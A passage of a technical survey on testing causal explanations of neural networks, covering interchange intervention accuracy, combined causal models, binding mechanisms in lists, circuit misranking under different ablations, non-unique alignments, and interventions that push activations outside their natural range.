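Bucketing puts the unexplained inputs in their own bucket, but another algorithm may explain them. Some circuit studies give reasons to expect this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, and that averaging over the task may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) groups prompts about Mary and John by the components that process them and finds several families of circuits. In Gemma, these families cut across the researchers' labelled sentence templates, so grouping by template would have missed them.

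Different components can do interchangeable work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swapped activations between groups of inputs called bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, IIA was 0.94 or higher for all 20 combinations of different bands, and within 0.004 of the IIA for swaps within a band. One explanation covered all the bands, so splitting the inputs would not have helped.

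Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a formal way to use several algorithms at once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "this layer holds X + Y" were partly right, which suggested that the network was at different stages of the sum for different inputs.

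A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. For example, the network might compute X + Y first when X is at most 3, Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and X + Y + Z in one step when X is larger. When an input uses one algorithm, the variables of the others take an empty value.

One of the algorithms is trivial and says only that the layer holds whatever determines the final answer. It is always faithful and explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial algorithm:

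$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

In their graphs, each pair of inputs has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swap directions succeed. For each algorithm, a greedy search adds inputs, the best connected first, as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. The largest group is assigned to its algorithm, and the search repeats on the remaining inputs. They designed this as a more flexible replacement for the exact clique, in which one failed swap disqualifies a set.

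Lowering the threshold makes a hypothesis stronger but less faithful. Pîslar and colleagues measured this trade-off in layer 7 on an addition task and in layer 10 on a task with 64 logical expressions. Each expression joins two truth values, X and Y, with AND or OR, and may negate X, Y or the whole result. When they required perfect agreement, single algorithms explained at most half of the logical expressions. Combining two raised this to 75 per cent in some cases and 88 per cent in another. At a threshold of 0.8, single and combined algorithms all covered every input, so combining them no longer helped.

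The figures for perfect agreement need a baseline, however. X is true in 32 of the 64 expressions. If a site has no effect, the hypothesis that it carries X is exact on those 32, because source and base always have the same value of X. Of the other 32 expressions, 16 have the same value for X after any negation is applied to it, so a second hypothesis about that variable is exact on them. A site with no effect could therefore reach 50 per cent with one algorithm and 75 per cent with two. Only the 88 per cent result is clearly above that baseline, by eight expressions. In the addition task, the baseline for one algorithm is lower, at 100 of the 1,000 inputs, because each number has ten possible values.

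Strength also counts single inputs, while each test uses a pair. The procedure scores only swaps within a group, so a single algorithm that covers 32 inputs has passed tests on 25 per cent of the ordered pairs. A model that adds a second algorithm for 16 more inputs has passed tests on about 31 per cent. Strength rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which makes the gain look much larger.

### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

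One objection to all these methods is that a researcher who picks the inputs after running the swaps can make almost any hypothesis look good. In the three-bit network, for example, the claim that the site carries o₁ is completely wrong. Yet on the four inputs with o₃ true, the network and the algorithm both return true after every swap, so the claim is exact on half of the inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead fish's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Similarly, several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing a finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. For a group of inputs, one alternative is that the site does nothing.

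Li and colleagues use classifiers to answer the objection that a group could be an accident of the sampled swaps. If it were, no rule could predict which new inputs belong to it. In the logic task, classifiers trained on the three bits and those trained on internal features both predicted membership well and mostly agreed with each other. For the cities, a classifier trained on internal features reproduced the grouping with 90 per cent accuracy.

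This answers the worry about chance but not the problem of empty tests. Training a classifier to recognise English-speaking cities doesn't show that the swapped subspace has any effect. Similarly, "o₃ is true" is a perfectly predictable group on which the false claim about o₁ is exact. The evidence from the list of names is better because it includes new swaps among the prompts that the position rule selected, and most of those swaps should have changed the answer.

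A convincing report would therefore fix the membership rule, draw new inputs, and give the share of inputs that the rule admits, along with separate scores for changed and unchanged pairs inside the group. Geiger, Richardson and Potts adopted an early version of this check in 2020 when they required a changed pair, but neither the 0.98 threshold nor the definition of strength includes it. Even a group that passes the check supports the explanation only for inputs like its members. In the first target bucket of the logic task, the explanation "the site carries o₅" predicts every swap correctly, but someone who used it to edit the network on other inputs would get wrong answers.

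## Whether the choices change which algorithm is credited

A change of pairs, variables or statistic can move a score a long way without changing anyone's mind about the network. It matters more if it would have led researchers to credit a different algorithm. Suppose a researcher tests two algorithms, H and H′, on the same pairs. The pairs on which both match the network, or neither does, cancel out:

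$$\mathrm{IIA}(H)-\mathrm{IIA}(H')=P(\text{only }H\text{ matches})-P(\text{only }H'\text{ matches})$$

Weighting the pairs differently can change the sign of this difference only if each algorithm is right on some pairs where the other is wrong. This is likely in language models, which simple algorithms rarely match everywhere. In the three-bit example, however, the o₃ hypothesis matches on all 64 pairs, so no dataset can rank the false o₅ hypothesis above it. A skewed dataset can only narrow the gap between them.

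### Lists of two and lists of twenty

The best-documented case concerns how language models keep track of which things belong together. A model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?" Several research groups credited this to a positional mechanism, in which the model works out that pie is in the second clause and returns the person from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that the evidence was strong only for lists of two or three clauses. Studies with seven clauses also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

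They propose two further mechanisms. A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to look up its partner, and a reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer. The pointer is needed because a language model cannot attend to later words. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot reach the earlier word "Tim", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with tea. Instead, it can store a pointer to Tim at the word "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to Tim.

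To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs on which each predicts a different word. This is their example:

| Clause | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The experimenter copies the activations at the last word of the source into the run on the base. If these activations hold a position, "clause 2", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the base. If they hold the word from the question, "Ann", it should answer "ale". If they hold a pointer to the source's answer, it should answer "pie". If the swap does nothing, it should still answer "tea". A list of two or three clauses contains fewer than four different answers, so no single pair of short lists could separate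 all four possibilities.

With 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism explained nearly all of the answers when the swapped position was at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20 per cent when it was in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. The rest clustered near the position that the positional mechanism would pick, so positional information is imprecise in the middle of the list but not absent. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found a similar split between the ends and the middle when they bucketed ten-name lists.

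The result was still ambiguous because "pie" is also the source's answer, so a swap that simply copied the answer would look like a reflexive mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the base. The same swap no longer produced the source's answer, but a swap one layer later did. This is consistent with the earlier layer holding a pointer, which has nothing to point to in the base, and the next layer holding the answer itself.

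They then combined the mechanisms into one causal model. If the swap brings in position i_P, a question word that belongs to group i_L and a pointer to group i_R, the model gives the answer from group i the score

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centered on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. The other two terms each add a spike at one group. With 20 groups, there are 44 parameters to fit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to swaps in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means the distributions are identical. Each group in this task has three words, and the columns show which of the three the question asks for.

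| Model of the retrieval | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

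Removing the lexical term hardly matters when the answer is the first word of a group, and removing the reflexive term hardly matters when it is the third. This fits the backward-looking attention, since only the first word has no earlier word in its group to attend to.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the average of 0.95 as 95 per cent agreement, but it is not an IIA of 0.95. They averaged the network's output over 150 swaps for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R before comparing it with the model, so errors on single swaps could cancel. Even an uninformative model scores about 0.5 on this scale.

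The table also shows that the rival's score depends heavily on how a researcher states it. The exact positional mechanism averages 0.44, which is worse than equal probabilities, because the measure penalises a model that puts all its probability on one word when the network spreads probability over several. Blurring the position raises the average to about 0.76 without adding another mechanism. Treating position as imprecise therefore explains much of the gap between the old account and the new one, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explain the rest.

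The credited algorithm does change, but the earlier results may still hold for the inputs used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test for every list length from 3 to 20. The positional mechanism worked at the ends of lists of every length, but it weakened in the middle as lists grew. In a list of two, every clause is at an end. The mistake was to extend the earlier result to lists that nobody had tested.

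When Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose pairs on which the positional mechanism agreed with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. A positional hypothesis would do well on such pairs at any list length, so longer lists alone would not have exposed the problem either. They also found that as they added filler sentences between the groups, up to a total of 10,000 tokens, the lexical effect declined and the positional and mixed effects rose slightly.

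### How many units to swap

The next case holds the inputs fixed and varies how much of the network each swap replaces. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits, then built smaller versions that keep only some of the units in the second hidden layer. One method merges units using learned linear maps, another drops the units whose activations vary least, and a third drops units at random. The smaller network serves as the high-level model.

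Each test uses two images and swaps each retained unit with probability p. The score is the share of tests in which the full and reduced networks predict the same digit after the swaps. With 256 units, each test swaps about 26 on average when p = 0.1 and 128 when p = 0.5.

| Units kept | Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Merging | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| 64 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.633 | 0.364 |
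| 128 | Merging | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| 128 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| 256 | Merging | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| 256 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| 256 | Dropping random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The interchange score of the same merged network with 256 units falls from 0.984 at p = 0.1 to 0.559 at p = 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.90 for a faithful abstraction, this network and the other two with 256 units would pass easily at p = 0.1 and fail badly at p = 0.5.

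The ranking of the methods is much more stable. The only reversal is at 128 units, where merging leads by 0.039 at p = 0.1 and trails by 0.010 at p = 0.5. The error bars at p = 0.5 are ±0.046, wide because they stay valid however often the experimenter checks the results. But the deficit is unconvincing even by an ordinary calculation, since the difference between two scores near 0.5, each from 5,000 independent tests, has a standard error of about 0.010. At 256 units, dropping low-variance units leads at both values of p, by 0.006 at p = 0.1 and 0.130 at p = 0.5. At 64 units, merging leads at both, though the two intervals nearly overlap at p = 0.5.

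Asiaee also varied the measure of disagreement for one fixed abstraction. When p was 0.2 or less, a count of mismatches, a capped Kullback–Leibler divergence and a capped squared distance all gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping intervals. At p = 0.5, the mismatch count gave 0.674 and the capped divergence 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap. Asiaee concludes that the choice of measure can change qualitative conclusions when swaps are large.

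That is true of a pass mark of, say, 0.65. But one number is a share of matching answers and the other is a distance between probability distributions, so they can differ without implying different conclusions about the network. A reversal would require the two measures to rank a pair of abstractions differently, which a test of one abstraction cannot show. The competitors in these experiments are also compressed copies of the same network, not readable algorithms, so a change in their order would change which compression method looks best.

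### Giving the worse circuit the higher score

Circuit researchers face a similar question when a search returns several candidates and they keep the one with the best score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this picks the wrong circuit. They scored each circuit on 100 validation prompts by running it with every excluded connection replaced and measuring how far its predictions were from the full network's. They then judged it on 100 new prompts by how often it gave the same answer as the full network. In the task of completing a year, any later year counted as correct. They compared circuits in pairs of the same size, and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the new prompts.

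Validation replaced activations with those from another prompt (resampling), average activations, or zeros. Four automated search methods found the circuits, with 30 runs per method and task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for four tasks in pretrained language models and, in brackets, the average loss on the new prompts in percentage points.

| Search method | Another prompt | Average | Zeros |
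|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The first column needs a cautious reading. Geng and colleagues always used resampling on the new prompts, so here validation and final judgement use the same kind of intervention. They use different prompts and different measures, a divergence in one case and a count of matching answers in the other. The losses are also small. One point is one prompt in a hundred, and two nearly equal circuits will often swap ranks between samples of that size.

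The other columns show the effect of the intervention alone, because the circuits and their order on the new prompts stay fixed. Over all four methods, the share of misranked pairs rises from 18.0 per cent with resampling to 27.6 per cent with averages and 41.2 per cent with zeros. Changing the scoring formula makes much less difference. With resampling, two other common scores misrank 16.4 and 17.6 per cent of the pairs.

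Geng and colleagues found larger losses when they made the candidate circuits themselves by swapping some connections of a published circuit for others. For the year task in GPT-2, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4 per cent with resampling to 53.4 per cent with zeros, which is no better than chance. The circuits with the higher scores were on average 25.5 points worse.

Some of these tests used small artificial networks whose mechanism is known in advance. In one of them, intervening with zeros gave an altered circuit a higher score than the true one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. With resampling, this happened in 1.1 per cent of comparisons, and the average loss was 0.07 points. In this case, the choice of intervention determines whether a researcher would credit the true circuit or an altered one.

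Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the altered signals that reach the circuit from outside. To check this, they chose 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full network's own signals, which corrected the order in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so some successes on the validation prompts could be luck, and they counted only those that also held on the new prompts. They acknowledge that restored signals may also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself. They add that agreement with the network's answers does not prove that a circuit uses the network's mechanism, so most of their results concern rankings of behaviour.

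The ranking of single components can also depend on what else an experimenter changes. The GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John has main heads that write out the name and backup heads that take over if the experimenter disables the main ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares this with a standard puzzle about causes, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. A standard measure, which changes one component at a time, obscures the main heads' role in the same way. A measure that also varies sets of other components ranks the main heads above their backups. The choice of measure therefore affects which parts of the network seem to carry out the proposed algorithm, while the algorithm stays the same.

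### Several perfect scores on one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that, unlike in the cases above, candidates can also tie on every defensible test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many algorithms compute XOR using different intermediate variables. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, and another checks for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first".

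Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms by trying every group of units as a possible site for each variable. Both reached an IIA of 1, with 159 different perfect alignments between them, not counting redundant ones. When the researchers looked for circuits first, they found 85 that computed XOR without error, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Of the other networks they trained on such logical tasks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect alignment. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as network size increased, and the number typically fell when one network had to learn several tasks.

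Choosing better input pairs does not help much with XOR. It has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so an experimenter can run all 16 ordered pairs. Choosing pairs on which the two algorithms predict different outputs is not enough either, because that works only for hypotheses about the same site. Each XOR algorithm has its own alignment, so the experimenter makes a different swap for each one, and both predictions can be correct.

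Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If an alignment may use any invertible map of a layer's activations, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. Most published alignments allow only rotations or similar linear maps.

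In outline, the argument is that an unrestricted map can relabel the states in any way. It stores the algorithm's variable in some of the new coordinates and everything else in the rest. After a swap, the coordinates form a new combination, which the map can translate into any state that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The assumptions guarantee that such a state exists. The network's weights still compute the output, but from a state that the map determines.

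The experiments largely support this. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm about names in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the equality task from the original DAS work, linear maps scored much lower in the last layer than in the earlier ones, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly in all three. One algorithm, which stores the first input, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

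Testing with names that had not appeared in training exposed one of these alignments, because the flexible map's IIA on them was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of pairs. New inputs are therefore a useful check on alignments that a powerful map has memorised. They don't help with the XOR network, where the perfect alignments use simple groups of units and there are no new inputs apart from noise.

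Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the same motions with different underlying quantities. If two accounts of a network predict its behaviour equally well and both allow someone to control it, a user may not care which is right. The argument is weaker for a researcher who wants to know what would happen outside the tested swaps, where the two accounts may make different predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network. They doubt that choosing the simplest algorithm would settle the question, because it is hard to justify rejecting an algorithm for having one more component than its rival. Most of their networks are tiny, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers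 of a larger one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They leave open whether large language models also have many valid explanations. Asiaee similarly distinguishes estimating a score precisely from establishing that it identifies the causal structure of interest.

### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence for reversals is uneven. The study of lists is the only one in which researchers credited a pretrained model with a different algorithm after the inputs and pairs changed. In the digit experiments, the verdict changed but the ranking stayed almost the same, while in the circuit experiments the ranking of candidates changed. None of these studies tested several complete algorithms across the same grid of choices.

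Such an experiment would start from a network whose algorithm is known, like the artificial ones that Geng and colleagues used. Researchers would train an alignment for each of several rival algorithms, including some that compute the same answers differently, using the same kind of map and the same number of pairs. They would then score every algorithm on random pairs, on pairs that distinguish the rivals, and on changed and unchanged pairs separately, as PLOT does. For each set of pairs, they would report the mean, a high percentile and the largest error. They would also test a copy of the network with random weights and a set of unseen inputs to check whether the alignment alone could produce the scores.

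Current benchmarks do not provide this comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB that kept the benchmark's fixed pairs, so its results cannot show the effect of the pairing. The missing experiment would hold the search method fixed and vary both the pairing and the algorithm.

If the known algorithm came first in every cell of the grid, the choices would change the scores but not which algorithm is credited, at least for networks of that kind. If a rival scored higher in some cells by more than the sampling error, the credited algorithm would depend on the choices, and the grid would show which choices to avoid. If several algorithms tied for first in every cell, researchers would need other evidence to choose between them, such as checks on the intermediate variables that IIA doesn't measure.

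## Which internal states the interventions should reach

Most interchange tests fill a site with activations from a real run, but an algorithm usually makes predictions about other states too. For example, the hypothesis that a site holds a whole number from 0 to 3 predicts what the network will do at each value, including any that no input produces. Some researchers think a test should cover those values because they are part of the claim, while others disagree because they expect a network in a state it never normally enters to behave in ways that have little to do with how it normally works.

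### What a swap can reach

Swaps can combine values from different inputs in ways that no single input produces. Suppose four sites each hold a bit, and the four bits are equal on every real input. Real inputs then produce two of the 16 combinations. Swapping one site at a time adds the eight in which one bit differs from the other three. The remaining six, with two 0s and two 1s, appear only if the experimenter swaps at least two sites at once.

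Copying a site from real runs can only give it values that occur on real runs, however many sites the experimenter swaps. Méloux and colleagues illustrated this limit with a small test case in their 2026 study of simulated systems. An input X, which is 0 or 1, sets an intermediate variable M, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and M sets the output Y. Real inputs only produce M = 0 or M = 2. The low-level model returns 1 when M is at least 2, but under a false explanation it returns 1 when M is at least 1. These rules differ only at M = 1, which no swap can produce, so the false explanation matches the model on every swap.

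Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, state the general relation. A constructive abstraction, one of the strictest standard definitions, requires

$$\tau\big(L_{\Pi(S)\leftarrow z}(x)\big)=H_{S\leftarrow\tau(z)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x, every set S of high-level variables that are not inputs, and every state z of the sites Π(S) that carry them. In words, setting the sites to z and translating the result gives the same values as translating z first and setting the algorithm's variables to it. An interchange abstraction requires the same equation only for states of the form

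$$z=\big(L_{\Pi(S_1)}(x_1),\ \dots,\ L_{\Pi(S_n)}(x_n)\big)$$

where S₁ to Sₙ divide S into groups and each group takes its values from an ordinary run on its own source input. Every constructive abstraction is therefore an interchange abstraction, but the reverse fails if the equation breaks at a state outside this list, such as M = 1. An IIA of 1 is weaker still, because it compares only the final answers.

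Méloux and colleagues describe copying the network's actual state as a stronger condition than checking "any preimage", meaning any network state that translates into the right high-level value. This is compatible with Lorenz and Tull's result if "any" means one state chosen for convenience, because that state can behave well where the actual one does not, and copying the actual state would reveal the fault. A test of every state with that value includes the actual one, so it is at least as strict as copying the actual state.

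### Drawing states from the hypothesis

The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues propose, measures agreement over this wider set of states. It has two versions, which differ in where sampling starts:

$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow}=\mathbb E_{\nu,\ \mu\mid\nu,\ u}\Big[D\big(H_\nu(\tau(u)),\ \tau(L_\mu(u))\big)\Big]\qquad \mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow}=\mathbb E_{\mu,\ u}\Big[D\big(H_{\tau(\mu)}(\tau(u)),\ \tau(L_\mu(u))\big)\Big]$$

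Here u is the setting of the exogenous variables, ν and μ are interventions on the high-level and low-level models, and D measures how far apart the two results are. The top-down version, CAE↓, draws a high-level value and then picks a low-level state that translates into it. The bottom-up version, CAE↑, draws a low-level state and translates it upward. The definition also allows a maximum or another statistic, but all the experiments use the mean.

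The two versions weight the same disagreements differently. One of the study's systems is a fly embryo gene network in which the gene Wg has level 0, 1 or 2 and counts as active only at level 2. Top-down sampling makes Wg active in half of its draws. Bottom-up sampling with the three levels equally likely makes it active in a third, so an error that occurs only when Wg is active would get less weight.

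Méloux and colleagues state that CAE↑ and CAE↓ are zero in the same cases. This holds only if both give some weight to every state. If bottom-up sampling leaves out the unreachable states, CAE↑ can be zero for the false explanation with M while CAE↓ is not.

Top-down sampling has its own problem when several low-level states translate into the same high-level value but have different effects, because the score then depends on which of those states the sampler picks. Xia and Bareinboim point out in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of causal abstraction are not well defined in this case. For a language model, an experimenter would also need a rule for constructing activations that mean, say, "clause 7". The obvious source is a stored run in which the relevant clause was the seventh, but using activations from that run would make the test a swap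 again.

The study's sampler draws the number of variables to set at once, k, uniformly from 1 to the number of high-level variables (or a lower cap). It then chooses k variables at random and gives each an independent value drawn uniformly from its range. Intervening on several variables together can expose interactions that single-variable interventions miss.

The details of this rule affect the score. In the example with X, M and Y, a draw exposes the false explanation only if it sets M to 1 and leaves Y alone, since setting Y fixes the answer in both models. With no cap on k, and with Y among the variables the sampler can set, this happens in one draw in 18, so the mean error is about 0.06 if each mismatch counts as 1. Leaving Y out of the draws raises the mean error to 3/16, or 0.19. Under the study's criterion, a metric should give an invalid explanation at least 0.15, so the false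 explanation would fail only if the sampler cannot set Y.

CAE also tests the unmapped variables. With some probability, the sampler overwrites each one with noise: Gaussian noise for continuous variables, a change of −1, 0 or 1 for integers, and a random value for true-or-false variables. The high-level model does not change, so any effect on the mapped output raises the error.

The experimenter has to exempt some variables from this test. In a simulated transistor circuit, the wires between input and output correspond to no high-level variable, but they carry the computation, so adding noise to them would make a correct explanation fail. Méloux and colleagues label these wires "internal" and leave them undisturbed. In a neural network, most activations lie between the input and the answer, so the result could depend on which ones are exempted.

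### Ten systems and six hidden faults

The study compares CAE with more than 30 other metrics on ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, predators and prey, a magnet, the gene network, an old computer processor and a small transformer compiled from a program. For each system, the researchers also made invalid versions by damaging the low-level model, the explanation or the map between them. The causal metrics separated valid from invalid versions most reliably and applied to the most systems.

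CAE also worked as a graded measure on the gas. The error of the ideal gas law rose steadily with density. The error of the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles, stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density than the ideal gas law's did. Both laws failed at high density, as expected.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about neural networks. The metrics can access only the input tokens and output ranks of its one neural network, so CAE never intervenes on a hidden activation. The test of unmapped variables also covers few cases. According to one appendix, only the gene network and a logic circuit have unmapped variables, but according to another, the logic circuit has none. The gene network has two, both outputs of the single update step under test.

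The case for testing unmapped variables therefore rests mainly on six small experiments, each with a fault that ordinary observation would not reveal. A metric "catches" a fault if its scores for the valid and invalid versions differ significantly over 100 runs. In the table, "CAE without noise" means the version that does not intervene on unmapped variables.

| Fault in the invalid version | CAE | CAE without noise | IIA, as reported | IIA, from the definitions |
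|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmapped resource scales the prey population | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| 2. An unmapped backup path can switch on the output | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| 3. The intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| 4. The explanation adds a step that has no effect on the output | caught | caught | caught | caught |
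| 5. The explanation is wrong only at an unreachable value | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| 6. The explanation omits a step that does affect the output | caught | caught | missed | caught |

The last two columns differ on the fifth and sixth faults. The fifth is the example with M, where every swap puts 0 or 2 at the site, so IIA cannot catch it. In the sixth, the low-level model computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. With 0 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping m makes the model return 5, but the explanation predicts 2, so IIA should catch this fault easily. The labels of the two experiments may have been switched in the reported results, but IIA would catch two of the six faults either way.

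IIA arguably should not catch the third fault. The low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. A swap copies m from the same source in both models, and both return 2x + 3, where x is the source input. CAE catches the error because the map requires the two values of m to be equal. If the map multiplied the low-level m by 1.5, the explanation would be exact. IIA does not depend on how the map converts values, so it can test whether a site plays a variable's role but not which units the variable is in.

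Neither sampling direction was always better. In the gene network with its causal rule reversed, top-down sampling gave the higher error. Méloux and colleagues explain that bottom-up sampling drew only states that the input distribution can reach, while top-down sampling directly set the high-level values that reveal the fault. When they added noise to the gene outputs, top-down sampling detected the fault within 25 to 30 draws, and bottom-up sampling took longer. Bottom-up draws often fell close to the boundary between two high-level values, where noise can change the translation, so even the valid explanation scored worse.

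With the unreachable value of M, testing unmapped variables made detection harder because the noise occasionally pushed the valid system into the same unusual region. This raised its error, bringing it closer to the invalid system's.

Rischel and Weichwald showed that, with a maximum, the total error of successive simplifications is at most the sum of their individual errors, and CAE can also keep this property. Méloux and colleagues prove this for a mean, with D as the total variation distance, provided that sampling a detailed state in two stages gives the same distribution as sampling it in one.

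### Activations outside the normal range

The opposing worry is that interventions push a network into states where it behaves unnaturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this affects ordinary swaps as well as artificial values. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its highest point gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper extends the proof to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, so exhaustive swapping will leave the natural region in nearly all cases.

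Three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to Wu and colleagues' price experiment, produced altered states that were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The results may still be right, because a change that doesn't affect later layers doesn't undermine most claims.

A small network shows when an intervention can do harm. It takes four numbers as input, has three hidden units, and outputs "A" if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. The natural inputs include (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to each B input, and the network then classifies both as A. For the first input, the third unit alone causes the change. For the second, the change comes from the first unit,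 which also produces the "A" output for one of the natural A inputs.

An interchange intervention can also activate the silent unit. Copying the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and the third unit then supplies 1.0 of the total of 2.0. Both inputs belong to class A and the network still outputs "A", so IIA would count this as a success even though half of the signal came from a unit that no natural input activates.

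Such an effect can also stay hidden in one context but change the answer in another. In an extension of the network, the same altered state gives "A" when a context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above, although natural inputs never give "C" while that value is below 1. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the interventions move the activations.

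The second of the six faults has the same structure. The output is true if m is true or if exactly one of two unmapped bits, a and b, is true, but without intervention the two bits never differ. Méloux and colleagues count this backup path as a fault in the explanation that omits it. By Grant and colleagues' definition it is a hidden pathway, and an intervention that activates it can mislead researchers about the natural mechanism. Both descriptions are accurate. An explanation of how the network gets its answers on real inputs can omit the path, but not if it also claims that the output will stay the same whatever happens to a and b.

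Adding noise to the unmapped variables is the riskier choice when the claim concerns natural behaviour, because it can lead an experimenter to reject a good explanation over effects that never occur in use. The experimenter can instead fill these variables with values from other real runs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did with their circuits. This resampling ensures that each value occurs naturally, but it can still combine values in unnatural ways.

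Another compromise is to check one step at a time. The experimenter sets the inputs to one step of the algorithm, compares only that step's result with the network's, and passes nothing on to later layers. Strange combinations are then less likely to cause further errors. However, this check can accept the claim that a unit is constant when it is constant only on the data, even if an intervention further upstream would change it.

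### Planted pathways in language models

It is hard to measure how often successful interventions depend on hidden pathways, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which ones do. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and another was to choose "he" or "she". Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest signal it received on any benchmark prompt, so it never fired on those prompts without an intervention. Switching the units off then showed which successful interventions needed them.

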